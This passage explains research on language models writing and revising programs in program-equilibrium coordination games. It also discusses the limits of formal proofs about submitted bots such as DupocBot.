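Lin and colleagues use a language model as an "approximate interpreter" in place of a proof search. The model, again o4-mini, reads one player's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and scores from trial games. The players take turns doing this. In three simple coordination games, they quickly reached the best joint result. In a harder game, where the players must collect food together on a grid, results were unstable and got worse in later steps. All of these tasks reward the players for working together, so the experiments don't test what happens when one player could gain by defecting.

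No model in either study proves anything about itself. The models predict what programs will do, sometimes wrongly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal verification, and left open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checked safety standards. Language models can help to prove things about small programs, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues' library, but those proofs are about DupocBot and its opponents, which are very different programs from the models that wrote the proofs.

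A language model or a person could still use such a proof by submitting DupocBot to play on their behalf. The other player can then read the program without understanding whoever submitted it. The proof covers what DupocBot does in the game, but not how the model or person decided to submit it.
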